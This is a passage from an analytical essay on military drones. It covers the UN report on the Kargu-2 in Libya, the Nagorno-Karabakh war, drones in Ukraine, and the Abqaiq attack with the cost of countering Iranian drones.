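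Experts disagreed in 2021 about what the passage showed. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, told Vincent that it "heavily implies" the use of machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used that way but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also pointed out that howitzers and long-range rockets were firing in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute any death to one weapon.

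STM's statements conflict. Its marketing described onboard machine-learning software that could respond to targets including people. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), international law professor Hitoshi Nasu took the drone to be an anti-personnel weapon designed to select human targets. After the UN report, the company denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Neither statement settles much, because STM had reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy when selling it and to play it down when facing accusations about killer robots.

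Kallenborn pointed out that a Kargu-2 flying autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Wreckage and video therefore can't show which mode was used. The drone's settings or the testimony of whoever launched it could, but neither appears to have become public since.

### Ignored, then overstated

On 1 June 2021 KPBS (2021), a public radio station in San Diego, carried a national story with a headline about the first battlefield killing by an autonomous drone. Vincent quotes another headline from the same week suggesting that the age of autonomous killer robots "may already be here". Some reporters were more careful. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) noted that the panel had not specified whether anyone had died. The UN could have cleared up the confusion but declined to comment, according to a press report in the AI Incident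 Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Even the Red Cross casebook is inconsistent. The first sentence of its introduction says that an autonomous weapon "might have been deployed" in Libya, then states as fact that the weapon targeted fleeing fighters.

The passage's vagueness probably contributed both to specialists overlooking it and to journalists later overstating it. It gave no date, place or victim and appeared in a background section on how arms shipments had changed the war, so it was easy to skip. Once a journalist had picked it out, there were no details to rule out the most dramatic reading. If the report had said that a Kargu-2 hit a parked truck near a named town on a named day, and that the panel did not know who had chosen the target, specialists could have investigated the strike and headline writers would have found it harder to exaggerate.

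The attention also went to the less useful finding, the claim about autonomous killing. The same two paragraphs describe Turkish forces using jamming, surveillance, artillery and drones together to strip an army of its air defences. This second claim is much better supported, and more armies had reason to care about it in 2021.

### A recorder with another job

The panel was sometimes meticulous. In January 2020 it became suspicious of a cargo ship called the Bana, which had sailed from Turkey for Tunisia. The ship's tracking signal disappeared for about 62 hours on a stretch that should have taken 30. The panel found a fuel receipt from the port of Tripoli dated during that gap, photographs the crew had taken of howitzers and anti-aircraft guns on board, and testimony that three crew members had given to Italian authorities. Its account of this one ship fills six pages, while its annex on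 the Kargu-2 is a single page of graphics.

The difference follows from the panel's job, which was to show that states were breaking the embargo. The presence of a Turkish weapon in Libya was enough to show that, however the weapon chose its targets. The panel had drawn up a list of twelve indicators for ships, such as frequent name changes and containers stacked to hide the deck, and it reported a vessel only if several were present. It had a similar list for suspicious flights, but nobody had asked it for one on what the weapons could do.

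The panel's standards of proof varied for the same reason. To investigate explosive attacks on civilians, it required at least three kinds of source, from a list that begins with two eyewitnesses or victims. It barred social media as evidence unless other sources backed it up. The section containing the Kargu-2 passage rests mainly on one general footnote, which lists confidential military contacts, UN mission reports, two research papers, the panel's own analysis and "social media commentary". A few statements have their own footnotes, but the claim about autonomous attacks does not, so readers can't tell which of the listed sources supports it. One of the two papers is Pack and Pusztai, so agreement between their history and the panel's is weaker evidence than it seems.

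Turkey and the Emirates knew best how their weapons had performed, but describing it would have meant admitting that they had violated the embargo. The panel wrote to both governments about arms supplies and received little or no answer. Haftar's liaison officer did not respond to its letters.

Libyans who had seen the fighting mostly supported one side or the other. According to Lacher, when pictures of a crashed drone appeared, each side would claim it belonged to the enemy. One video of Syrian mercenaries circulated with two soundtracks, one placing it in Tripoli and the other in Syria. A year before the Kargu-2 passage appeared, Lacher wrote that the UN's annual reports on the embargo were "of purely academic interest" because the Security Council no longer acted on them.

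One government, the United States, did seek technical evidence. When Haftar's forces abandoned al-Watiya, they left behind a Pantsir in fairly good condition. A militia took it, and after negotiations the United States acquired it for a programme that studies foreign weapons and flew it out of the country. American engineers could have learned far more from it than anyone could from the videos, but governments usually keep such findings secret. Because removing weapons from Libya also breaks the embargo, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya asked Washington for an explanation in July 2020. It received a reply without relevant information the following January and recorded a violation.

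The panel ended its report with twelve recommendations on smuggling aircraft, fuel shipments, detained migrants and frozen bank assets. None concerns weapons technology. Government experts were discussing possible rules for autonomous weapons at the time under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but the panel did not recommend sending them its finding.

### Counting from photographs

Volunteers and small organisations fill part of this gap by counting destroyed equipment from published images. The best known is the Dutch site Oryx, whose list of TB2 strikes, *A Monument of Victory* (2021), contains 884 targets from eight conflicts, including Libya. Oryx includes a target only if a photograph or video shows its destruction. Readers can look at these images themselves, which makes the list easier to check than a sanctions report with confidential sources. The list can also be published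 faster, because no committee has to consider it first.

Much of the evidence for TB2 strikes is video from the drones' own cameras, and the operators choose which clips to release. Suppose a fleet makes 100 attacks, hits with 30 and publishes videos of 20 of the hits. A careful counter will list 20 hits and no misses. Pictures of wrecked TB2s come mainly from the other side, which has its own reasons for choosing what to publish. These images give a sound minimum for targets destroyed and another for drones lost. The ratio between the two is a poor measure of the drone's effectiveness, because nobody knows what share of either total the images cover.

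Oryx nonetheless introduces its list by arguing that the TB2 has "decided the fate of nations", and that Libya's internationally recognised government might well have been wiped out without it. Scholars still disagree about how much credit the drones deserve for such victories. The list can't resolve that dispute for Libya because it leaves out the jamming, frigates and artillery that cleared the way for the TB2s in 2020. It also leaves out the TB2 fleet of 2019, which Haftar's forces destroyed before any of that help arrived.

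## Judging whether a result will hold elsewhere: Nagorno-Karabakh

In 2019 Haftar's forces in Libya destroyed nearly all of the first TB2 drones that Turkey sent there. In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan flew the same model against Armenian forces and won the war in 44 days. A defence ministry assessing the TB2 then had two conflicting results, and had to work out which, if either, would hold in a war of its own.

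Armenia and Azerbaijan were fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous region that other states recognise as part of Azerbaijan. Most of its people were Armenian, and Armenian forces had taken it and seven surrounding districts in a war that ended in 1994. Azerbaijan wanted the land back and had oil and gas money to spend on its army.

### April 2016: the Harop

Azerbaijan attacked along the front on 2 April 2016, and the fighting lasted four days. On 4 April a cameraman for RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, filmed a drone diving behind a hill. RFE/RL's *Nagorno-Karabakh Witnesses Debut Of 'Kamikaze Drone'* reported within days that it was probably a Harop, an Israeli loitering munition with a 15-kilogram warhead, and that this may have been the type's first use in combat. Armenia's defence ministry said a drone had hit a bus carrying volunteers and killed seven people. The USC Institute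 of Armenian Studies counts more than half a dozen Harop attacks and at least eleven deaths, and reports that ground fire brought down several of the drones.

Outsiders therefore recorded this demonstration almost at once, but they disagreed about what it meant. RANE's *Azerbaijan and Armenia Rethink Their Strategies* (6 April 2016), an analysis from a risk-intelligence firm, concluded that Azerbaijan's advantages in technology and population had not been enough for outright victory. This was a fair description of those four days, since Azerbaijan had taken only two strategic heights.

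Five weeks later, Garibov (2016), in *Karabakh*, drew a different conclusion from the same fighting. None of Armenia's drones could carry weapons, and Azerbaijan's military budget was more than ten times Armenia's. Garibov expected technology to be crucial in any new war and wrote that Azerbaijan could use its Harops, along with two larger Israeli drones if it armed them, to suppress Armenia's air defences. Some of the evidence was weak, including an unconfirmed Azerbaijani claim of six precise Harop strikes. The forecast was still right about how the next war would go, but it was wrong about one of the aircraft, because the TB2, which Azerbaijan did not yet own, did most of the damage.

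RANE's analysts judged what the technology had achieved in a limited operation, while Garibov asked what it would achieve if Azerbaijan used much more of it.

### July 2020: a misleading success

The front was fairly quiet in 2018 and 2019, though both sides kept arming, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. On 12 July 2020 fighting broke out on the international border between Armenia and Azerbaijan, well north of Karabakh. Three days later, Armenpress reported in *Armenia downed 13 Azerbaijani UAVs during the 2-day confrontation* that, according to a former Armenian defence ministry spokesman, Armenia had shot down 13 Azerbaijani drones, ten of them combat types. An Armenian major-general boasted that the army had destroyed more than a dozen Israeli strike drones that had been "considered indestructible".

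On 21 July Armenia displayed the wreckage. Its spokeswoman posted photographs identifying four aircraft, none of them a Harop, according to Ripley's *Armenia claims Azerbaijani UAV kills*. Armenia may not have recovered every wreck, but the public evidence covered fewer than a third of the drones it claimed to have downed.

Even if the claim of 13 was true, it was a poor guide to a full-scale war. Watling (2021) argues in *Nagorno-Karabakh* that Armenia drew a "false lesson" from such skirmishes, because Azerbaijan's better equipment brought no decisive advantage when Azerbaijan used only a little of it. The Israeli military historian Eado Hecht (2022) suggests in *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War* that Armenia's defences may really have coped with loitering munitions, which have to fly within range of anti-aircraft guns to hit anything, or that Azerbaijan may have used so few that the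 Armenians became complacent. Either way, the TB2 changed the situation because it could hit targets up to eight kilometres away. Azerbaijan had reportedly bought it only that June, so Armenia's newest evidence was out of date within weeks.

Armenia had also made poor use of the years after 2016. In 2016 its deputy defence minister confirmed that Israel had offered it drones too and that it had declined. It later bought old Osa air-defence vehicles from Jordan. *A Look at the Military Lessons of the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* (Kofman 2020) cites this purchase as a sign that the army had failed to adapt "in almost every respect". RCDS's *From Setbacks in 2016 to Disaster in 2020*, by the Armenian analyst Eduard Arakelyan, blames commanders who kept relying on fixed fortifications. *A Failure to Innovate* (Amirkhanyan 2022), in the US Army War College's journal, traces the defeat to doctrine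 inherited from the Soviet Union. These were largely failures to act, but the misjudgement in July probably made them worse, since a government that thinks it has just beaten its enemy's best drones has little reason to hurry.

### How Azerbaijan's method worked

Azerbaijan won the war that began on 27 September 2020, but its first attacks went badly. *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War, Two Weeks In* (Kofman and Nersisyan, 2020) reports that Azerbaijani armoured units attacked for three days, lost dozens of vehicles to anti-tank missiles and artillery, and made limited gains in the south.

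Azerbaijan first sent decoys over the front. It had converted old Antonov An-2s, single-engine Soviet biplanes, to fly by remote control, and owned about sixty of them that August. When an Armenian battery switched on its radar to engage one, it revealed its position, and loitering munitions or radar-homing missiles attacked the battery. Turkish jamming equipment blinded some of the radars that survived. The tactic was old, and the Armenian magazine EVN Report compares it to Israel's use of decoy drones in Lebanon in 1982.

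The second part exploited a gap in Armenia's air defences. Most of Armenia's launchers were short-range Soviet models, such as the Osa and the Strela-10, which could not reach a TB2 at its usual height. The longer-range S-300s could, but their radars were built to track fast jets and disregarded small, slow objects. Armenia also had modern Tor vehicles that threatened drones. Hecht puts their number at six, far too few for the area, and Armenian commanders sent them out singly, so they could not cover one another.

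Largely unopposed, TB2s searched for guns, ammunition trucks and reserves behind the front, then dropped small guided bombs on them or passed their coordinates to the artillery. Watling considers the pairing of drones with artillery the most transferable lesson of the war, because it made cheap unguided shells accurate, even when fired from Second World War guns. The mountains were supposed to protect the defenders but often left them with a single road to the front, which a drone could easily watch.

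Finally, infantry took the ground. Gustav Gressel describes the routine in *Military lessons from Nagorno-Karabakh*, published just after the war by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Azerbaijan shelled a position, used drones to find the reserves so that artillery and missiles could hit them, overran the isolated defenders, and resupplied its guns at night. The next day it did the same elsewhere.

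The decisive battle, for the hilltop town of Shusha, took place in fog that kept the drones away. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces walked for five days through forests and ravines and climbed the cliffs to the town. Using grenades, portable missiles and artillery support, they fought some 2,000 Armenian troops in the streets. Azerbaijan took the town on 8 November, and the ceasefire followed within two days.

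Analysts disagree about how much of this Azerbaijan planned. Kofman and Nersisyan thought Azerbaijan improvised the drone campaign after the failed assaults. Jack Watling and Sidharth Kaushal, writing during the war in RUSI's *The Democratisation of Precision Strike in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict*, saw a coherent plan that resembled the US Army's AirLand Battle doctrine. The sixty converted biplanes suggest that Azerbaijan planned at least the attack on air defences, because converting that many aircraft takes time.

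### What the loss figures can support

Oryx (2020) kept a list of equipment losses for this war too, again counting only what photographs or video confirmed. It contains 1,676 Armenian items and 243 Azerbaijani ones. Azerbaijan captured 796 of the Armenian items, nearly half, and soldiers have to reach a vehicle to capture it. For most of the heavy equipment that Azerbaijan destroyed, the entries also name the weapon responsible, and adding them up gives these totals:

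| Armenian equipment destroyed | TB2 | Loitering munition | Spike anti-tank missile | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 85 | 13 | 23 | 23 |
| Towed guns | 131 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Rocket launchers | 61 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Air-defence missile systems | 19 | 11 | 0 | 3 |

These sums differ by up to five from Oryx's subtotals, and the TB2 shares credit with another weapon for two of the tanks listed under it. The last row shows how the drones divided the targets. All 19 air-defence systems credited to TB2s were Osas and Strela-10s, which could not reach the drones. Loitering munitions destroyed every Tor, Kub and S-300 launcher for which Oryx lists a cause. The TB2 thus became the war's best-known weapon partly because loitering munitions, whose footage was less striking, had dealt with the longer-range systems.

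Which weapon caused each loss is less certain than the losses themselves. TB2s filmed most of the published strikes, including some by loitering munitions, and Hecht warns that it is not always clear whether the TB2 made the strike or only filmed it. Azerbaijan also published only its successes.

The official claims are much less reliable. By 7 October Azerbaijan's defence ministry had claimed 61 air-defence targets. Two days later it cut that total to 27 without explanation and also lowered its totals for armoured vehicles and artillery. By the end of the war Armenia had claimed to have shot down 264 drones, but the documented number is about 26.

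Hecht used the photographic record to test the idea that drones had given Azerbaijan's infantry an easy victory. It shows 563 certain kills by drones, or 13 a day. If drones had caused the same share of all the kills Azerbaijan's president claimed, the rate would rise to 22 a day, which is considerable but not overwhelming. In December 2020, AP's *Azerbaijan says 2,783 troops killed over Nagorno-Karabakh* reported the first official counts of military dead, which were 2,783 for Azerbaijan and at least 2,718 for Armenia. Armenia's figure later rose to almost 4,000 dead and missing. Azerbaijan's losses show that its victory was not easy, but Hecht concludes that it could not have achieved what it did without drones.

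### Did anyone overlook it?

General newspapers paid the war little attention, but specialists had been writing about Karabakh and its drones for years. Garibov's forecast dates from 2016. In July 2020, Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Renewed Armenian-Azerbaijani Fighting Threatens to Escalate Further* pointed out that Azerbaijan had drones and anti-tank missiles that neither Armenia nor Russia could match. After that month's clashes, commentators warned of a first full-scale drone war, according to *Game of drones in the South Caucasus* from the Topchubashov Center, a research centre in Baku.

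Most analysts missed how far the drones would shift the balance. International Crisis Group's *Nagorno-Karabakh's Gathering War Clouds* (2017) warned that the two countries were closer to war than at any time since 1994, but judged that mountains confined ground operations to 150 kilometres of the front and that each side's ballistic missiles helped to deter the other from full-scale war. It treated drones as one weapon among several. The director of a Yerevan research institute dismissed the warning, complaining in ARKA's *Expert says accidental war in Nagorno-Karabakh impossible* (2017) that the group predicted war in every report.

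Analysts remained cautious after the war began. The Defense Post's *No Rapid Victory in Sight for Caucasus Rivals in Karabakh*, a news report from early October 2020, quoted several who doubted that either side could break through. Tom de Waal, a leading expert on the region, thought the terrain, the heavy weapons and the nearby towns made the war very hard to win. On 14 October Kofman and Nersisyan estimated that Azerbaijan had taken perhaps 2.8 per cent of the territory. They saw "little evidence" that it would make tremendous progress in the coming weeks, but it won less than four weeks later.

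In December Kofman admitted his mistake. He had expected the terrain to protect the Armenians, which it did in the north, where Azerbaijan barely advanced, but not in the flatter south. He also noted a considerable lag between the destruction of Armenian equipment and the loss of territory. For two weeks the strikes seemed to change nothing on the map, while ammunition ran short and fewer reserves reached the front each day. Territory is normally a sensible measure, but an analyst who used it to judge the drones was relying on an indicator that changed late.

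In April 2021, the trade magazine European Security & Defence called Azerbaijan's victory unremarkable given the forces arrayed against Armenia, but few people had written that in early October 2020.

Neither the weapons nor the aftermath was overlooked. Within about a year of the war, think tanks in London, Berlin and Washington had published their lessons, the US Army's journals had begun to, and Ho (2021) had drawn lessons for Singapore's air defences. It was difficult to judge which of those lessons would hold elsewhere.

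### The case that Karabakh revealed something new

Uzi Rubin, the first head of Israel's missile defence organisation, made the boldest claim about drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh war. He called it "the first postmodern conflict", in which unmanned aircraft had worn down a conventional army until it was powerless. Hecht's figures are evidence against this claim.

Watling and Kaushal made a more careful argument, based partly on cost, that armies everywhere should expect attacks on their rear areas. They observed that Azerbaijan, with a defence budget of under $2 billion, had struck command posts, supplies and reserves deep behind the front with a precision once limited to great powers. A Harpy loitering munition cost about $70,000, while the interceptors that rich countries fired at such weapons cost between $1.5 million and $5 million each, so a poor attacker could exhaust a rich defender.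 But they added that "none of these capabilities are alone transformative", and Watling later wrote that Azerbaijan's techniques would not have worked as decisively against a major power.

Gressel applied the war's lessons to Europe. Since the Cold War, most European armies had scrapped their mobile anti-aircraft guns. None had an armoured air-defence vehicle that could combine radar returns from several sources to pick out small drones, and only France and Germany had short-range jammers. ECFR published his conclusion that most EU armies, especially the smaller ones, would do "as miserably as the Armenian army" in a modern war. This argument is hard to dismiss because it rests on an inventory of missing defences and would hold even if the drones were not revolutionary.

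### The case that drones did not change war

Kofman called the war "an evolution more so than a revolution" in air power. He argued that drones had given a middling country the advantages of an air force for less money, and that airpower has devastated poorly defended ground forces for generations. He warned against carelessly extending the result to Russia or China, whose air defences work as connected networks. Hecht judged that a well-equipped conventional air force would have done at least as well as Azerbaijan's drones, and perhaps better, because its bombs are bigger.

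Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky (2021), in *Beware the Hype*, compared Karabakh with Ukraine before 2022, Syria and Libya for the Defense AI Observatory, a German military research project. They concluded that none of the four wars was "game changing" and that success went to whoever had connected sensors, jammers, weapons and commanders into a working system. They blamed part of the excitement on "warstreaming", the publication of battlefield video. Such video favours drone strikes over radar jamming, which produces nothing to film.

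*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, by Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (*International Security*, spring 2022), is the most systematic test. It checks three claims made by drone enthusiasts against the wars in Libya, Syria and Karabakh. The claims are that drones favour the attacker, help the weak against the strong, and make close combat unnecessary.

The best evidence that the drones' success in Karabakh depended on local conditions is the difference in results between wars. Air defences in Libya and Syria had shot down some of the same types of drone that Azerbaijan used, so the aircraft alone cannot explain the outcome. Azerbaijan's drones succeeded because Armenia had obsolete launchers, poorly trained crews, weak jamming and unconnected radars, and because Turkey helped Azerbaijan. Drones also did not help the weaker side, since Azerbaijan was the stronger one and spent more than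 three times as much on defence as Armenia in 2020. The battle for Shusha could serve as evidence that drones did not replace close combat.

One piece of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They argue that the drones' advantage waned late in the war when Armenia brought in better equipment, including a Russian jamming system, Polye-21, that "proved very effective". But the source they cite, *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the system disrupted Azerbaijan's drones for only four days. Good jamming may have worked until Armenia ran out of it, or Azerbaijan may have needed only four days to get round it. The evidence from Karabakh fits both explanations equally well, and they lead to opposite forecasts.

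### Ukraine as the test

Ukraine already owned TB2s when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. In the first weeks the drones destroyed trucks and missile launchers in Russian columns that had advanced without working air defences, and the videos spread as they had in 2020. Russia then moved its main effort to the Donbas, where it set up overlapping missile systems and jamming behind a more settled front. Ukraine lost many of its TB2s, and by the summer it rarely risked the rest on strikes over the front line. The sceptics had predicted this outcome for the TB2 against a competent, connected defence.

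Meanwhile, Ukrainian workshops were building much smaller drones called first-person-view drones, or FPVs, which are quadcopters that a pilot wearing video goggles steers into a target. These one-way attack drones cost a few hundred dollars each. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on interviews with 38 soldiers, manufacturers and officials, Molloy reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPVs a year, a 900-fold rise (misprinted in the study as 900 per cent).

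Molloy attributes 60 to 70 per cent of Russia's equipment losses and about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties to small drones. These numbers may be generous, because some of Ukraine's best sources on drones are the people who fly and sell them, and because shortages of artillery shells have at times left Ukraine with little else to fire. But even half the lower figure would be nearly a third of the equipment losses of one of the world's largest armies.

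Russia had far more jammers than Armenia, and they stopped a great many drones. In 2023 most FPV drones used two radio bands, but operators then spread across frequencies from 300 to 1,200 megahertz, more than the jammers on the front could cover. Some drones gained software that steers them over the last stretch without a pilot's signal. Others trail a fibre-optic cable that carries video and commands, so radio jammers don't affect them.

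### The product and the class

A *product* is a particular weapon, such as the TB2 or the Harop, with its own size, altitude, price and radio link. Its *class* is everything that can do the same job at a comparable cost. In Nagorno-Karabakh, both weapons belonged to the class of cheap precision strike, whose job is to find and hit individual vehicles or soldiers for far less than it costs with crewed aircraft.

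Forecasts about the TB2 and about drones as a class fared differently in Ukraine because defenders counter specific products. A missile battery that can detect and hit a TB2 at several thousand metres makes the aircraft nearly useless over the front, since each one costs millions and a buyer has only dozens. The same battery does little against a quadcopter flying just above the trees, and firing an expensive missile at one is wasteful even when it hits. When a counter does work against one kind of drone, designers change the part that failed, and because the class has hundreds of manufacturers, it can survive the defeat of any one model.

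Kofman misjudged how the war would end, but he rightly doubted that the result would hold against a connected Russian defence and rightly warned that drones would spread faster than affordable counters. Hecht expected a strategic revolution but not a tactical one, because states and armed groups that could never afford an air force could now afford drones that did part of its work. That judgement has held up better than most of the argument over the TB2.

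The war in Ukraine has not borne out all three of the claims about drones that Calcara and colleagues tested. The claim that drones favor the attacker has done badly, even for small drones. Ukrainian soldiers say FPVs severely limit movement between trenches, which mostly helps the defender. The claim that drones help the weak against the strong is harder to judge, because drones have helped Ukraine hold off a larger army but Russia also builds them in huge numbers. Drones have not ended close combat, since infantry still fight for and hold the trenches.

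### Two errors of transfer

Armenia made most of the mistakes that sceptics use to explain its defeat in Karabakh. Its troops moved in the open by day and bunched together, and its air-defence vehicles sat in exposed positions. An army can take comfort from this only if it has checked that it doesn't have the same faults. Gressel found that most European armies shared the important ones, above all the lack of mobile air defence and jamming. Kofman, though a sceptic, made the same point about Western ground forces generally. Hecht also doubts that better fieldcraft would have saved the Armenians, since the terrain offered little cover and the drones found vehicles hidden under camouflage nets.

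Armenia made a version of this mistake in July 2020, when its officers attributed a small success to their own skill and did not ask what Azerbaijan had held back.

Enthusiasts were wrong to generalise from the result without stating its conditions. The claim that drones defeated a modern army omits that the army's launchers could not reach the drones, that it had almost no jamming, that the battlefield was next to Azerbaijan's own airfields, and that Turkey supplied equipment, planning and experienced operators. Russia, Armenia's ally, also stayed out of the fighting over Karabakh. A German military institute, quoted by Calcara and colleagues, concluded in 2021 that Germany's armed forces would hardly have stood a chance against an enemy with drones like Azerbaijan's. The institute may have been right about Germany's defences, but the TB2's later record in Russian-controlled airspace suggests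 that the drones would not have remained a threat for long to an army that fixed its air defences.

Sceptics could make this second error too. Calcara and colleagues note in a footnote that they studied medium-altitude, long-endurance drones of more than 600 kilograms, and in their conclusion that their findings cover only the current generation. But their title refers to drones in general, and they advise governments to be cautious about shifting towards "cheap and small platforms", which are mostly not the kind they studied. A minister who followed that advice in 2022 would have been right to hesitate over buying TB2s but wrong to hesitate over small quadcopters.

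Listing the conditions behind a result is not enough, because some are much easier to change than others. Armenia would have needed a great deal of money and several years to fix its lack of modern launchers. Failing radio links cost an attacker less to fix. Russian jamming was a real obstacle to Ukraine's FPV drones in 2023, and an analyst might have cited it as a reason why small drones would not matter. Within about two years, however, Ukrainian and Russian engineers had found a way round jamming by controlling drones through fibre-optic cable.

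## Why a documented threat goes unanswered: Yemen, Abqaiq and Iran's drones

A government can judge a new weapon correctly and still do too little about it. Iran's one-way attack drones have shown this over ten years, as later targets had ample information about earlier attacks. The Houthis used the drones in Yemen from 2016. Drones attacked Saudi oil plants in 2019, though who launched them is still disputed. Russia has launched Iranian designs at Ukraine since 2022, and in 2026 Iran fired thousands of drones at its Gulf neighbours and the American bases there.

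### The Qasef-1 in Yemen

Conflict Armament Research based its 2017 report on objects that its investigators had handled. According to the Emirati account, soldiers of the Presidential Guard stopped a truck carrying six partly assembled Qasef-1 drones in Marib on 27 November 2016. A seventh had crash-landed near Aden's airport eleven days earlier. The Houthis displayed the same model in February 2017 and claimed to have designed it.

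The investigators concluded otherwise from the serial numbers on the parts. All seven airframes had numbers beginning with 22, the prefix on Iran's Ababil drones, and some were consecutive. The gyroscopes were a type that Iran fits to another of its drones. Islamic State had captured one of those drones from an Iranian-backed force in Iraq, and its gyroscope's serial number was close to those found in Yemen. Evidently a single production line was supplying the Houthis in batches.

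The evidence about the attacks on Patriot radars was thinner. It came from interviews with confidential sources and senior officers in the Emirates, which were fighting the Houthis. They said the Houthis found the radars' coordinates in open sources, programmed them into the drones, and then fired missiles that a battery with a broken radar could not stop. The investigators did not say when these attacks happened or how many radars were hit. A sceptical reader in 2017 could accept that Iran was supplying the drones and still doubt how much damage they had done.

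CSIS's *Houthi Drones Used to Attack Patriot Sites* summarised the report in a paragraph, so missile-defence specialists did not need to read it in full.

The Houthis' drones then improved in public view. The Qasef-1 could fly about 200 kilometres, which kept it over Yemen. In mid-2018 the Houthis began using the Sammad, with an estimated maximum range of 1,500 kilometres, according to Conflict Armament Research's *Evolution of UAVs employed by Houthi forces in Yemen* (2020). Emirati forces captured one that June. The serial number had been ground off its German engine, but UN investigators recovered the number and traced the engine to a batch of 21 that the maker had exported to Athens in 2015 and that later went to Iran. The Emirates helped fund the 2020 study, which is a reason for some caution, but the UN did the tracing. Anyone who tracked range alone could have seen in the summer of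 2018 that Saudi oil plants were coming within range of drones launched from Yemen.

Saudi Arabia knew about the threat and responded to it. By its own count, the Houthis fired 1,204 drones and 1,207 missiles and long-range rockets across the border between March 2015 and August 2019. These figures appear in *Plugging the Gaps in Saudi Arabia’s Air Defenses*, which Michael Knights and Conor Hiney wrote for the Washington Institute soon after the Abqaiq attack. The Saudis moved many of their air-defence forces to the south-west, where crews became skilled at using human spotters to point a radar's narrow beam at targets too small for the radar to find unaided. By 2019 they had a fairly good defence against drones from Yemen.

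### Abqaiq, September 2019

The weapons that hit Abqaiq and Khurais on 14 September 2019 came from the north. Saudi Arabia's defence ministry counted 18 drones and seven cruise missiles, which stopped more than half of the country's oil output.

Knights and Hiney describe defences that were overstretched, badly coordinated and not on a wartime footing. Most of the batteries protecting the targets faced east, without all-round cover. The attackers' weapons flew in low from near the Iraqi and Kuwaiti borders, where radars were scarce and the curve of the earth hid anything close to the ground. Crews would have had two or three minutes between detection and impact, and their older short-range guns and missiles were built to hit aircraft. The defenders also failed to use social media posts and local reports that hinted at an attack, and they could not see Kuwait's radar data.

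Complacency in the north is the hardest of these failings to excuse. Four months earlier, on 14 May, two long-range drones launched from Iraq had attacked Saudi oil pumping stations, also at low altitude and from a direction the Saudis did not expect. Knights and Hiney think the attack may have been a test of the same weaknesses.

Ollie Ballinger's *Did Saudi Arabia Know an Attack was Coming?* presents evidence that the attack was not a complete surprise. Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites map the ground with radar on the same frequencies as the Patriot's, so a running Patriot radar leaves interference on their images. The satellites pass over roughly every five days, and their images roughly record when each battery was switched on.

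At Abqaiq, the Patriot radar appears in the images only three times between 2017 and the attack on 14 September 2019, twice in 2017 and once in May 2019, the month the pumping stations were attacked. It was off in the images from the three months before the Abqaiq attack. Images of Saffaniyah, a coastal plant about 200 kilometres south of Iran that processes oil from the world's largest offshore field, show no radar for three years. One then appeared on 9 September, five days before the Abqaiq attack, and stayed on until the 21st.

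Ballinger suggests that the Saudis expected an Iranian attack on their oil industry but guessed the wrong plant, and that Iran saw the radar come on and sent its weapons around it. Ballinger concedes that the timing could be a coincidence. The evidence comes from a single battery, whose crew might have switched on the radar for an exercise. A simpler explanation for the indirect route is that approaching from the north-west avoided the east-facing defences at Abqaiq. If the Saudis did have a warning, they acted on it in one place and left the radar at Abqaiq off. Switching it on might not have saved the plant, because the Patriot is not designed to intercept small drones or cruise missiles at low altitude.

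Washington and Riyadh blamed Iran within hours, although the Houthis had claimed the attack and Britain at first thought its origin unclear. If Iran was responsible, the attackers at Abqaiq were not the fighters who had demonstrated the drones in Yemen. Saudi planners had learned to expect drones from the Houthis, but had built the rest of their defences around aircraft and ballistic missiles from Iran and Iraq. Conflict Armament Research's finding that the Qasef-1 was Iranian was a good reason to expect drones from Iran too. But the investigators had presented it as evidence that Iran was arming the Houthis, so a reader concerned with smuggling had no reason to think about the oil plants.

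Iran's responsibility for the attack also makes Abqaiq a weaker example of a lesson missed in a peripheral war. Iran had watched Saudi air defences for decades and had a state's arsenal of cruise missiles, so the attack might have succeeded even if the Saudis had studied every drone the Houthis launched. According to Knights and Hiney, part of the surprise was that Iran dared to attack.

Saudi Arabia did not leave its oil fields so exposed again. In the first three weeks of the 2026 war, nearly 70 per cent of the drones and missiles it reported intercepting were headed for the oil-rich Eastern Province or for specific oil facilities, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. These reports count interceptions and not misses, so they can't show how well the defences worked, but crews were at least watching the oil sites.

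### Ukraine's cheap interceptors

Russia bought Iran's Shahed drones for its war on Ukraine and then built its own version, the Geran. It now launches 3,000 to 5,000 long-range attack drones a month, according to *Modern war and the systemic learning deficit in Western military institutions* (2026), written for the Lowy Institute by Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general. In an average month, that is more than twice as many as the Houthis fired at Saudi Arabia in four and a half years. Ryan argues that Western armed forces have watched Ukraine closely but learned little from it, and his main example is how Ukraine shoots down Shaheds.

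The difficulty is the cost gap between drones and the missiles used to shoot them down, which Watling and Kaushal had described in Karabakh. Ryan estimates that a Shahed costs Russia as little as $35,000. Ukraine's alternative to expensive missiles was the interceptor drone, a small, fast aircraft that an operator steers into the Shahed.

| Weapon | Price per shot | Compared with a $35,000 Shahed |
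|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | over $3 million | more than 85 times as much |
| NASAMS missile | just over $1 million | about 29 times as much |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $1,000 to $5,000 | 3 to 14 per cent |

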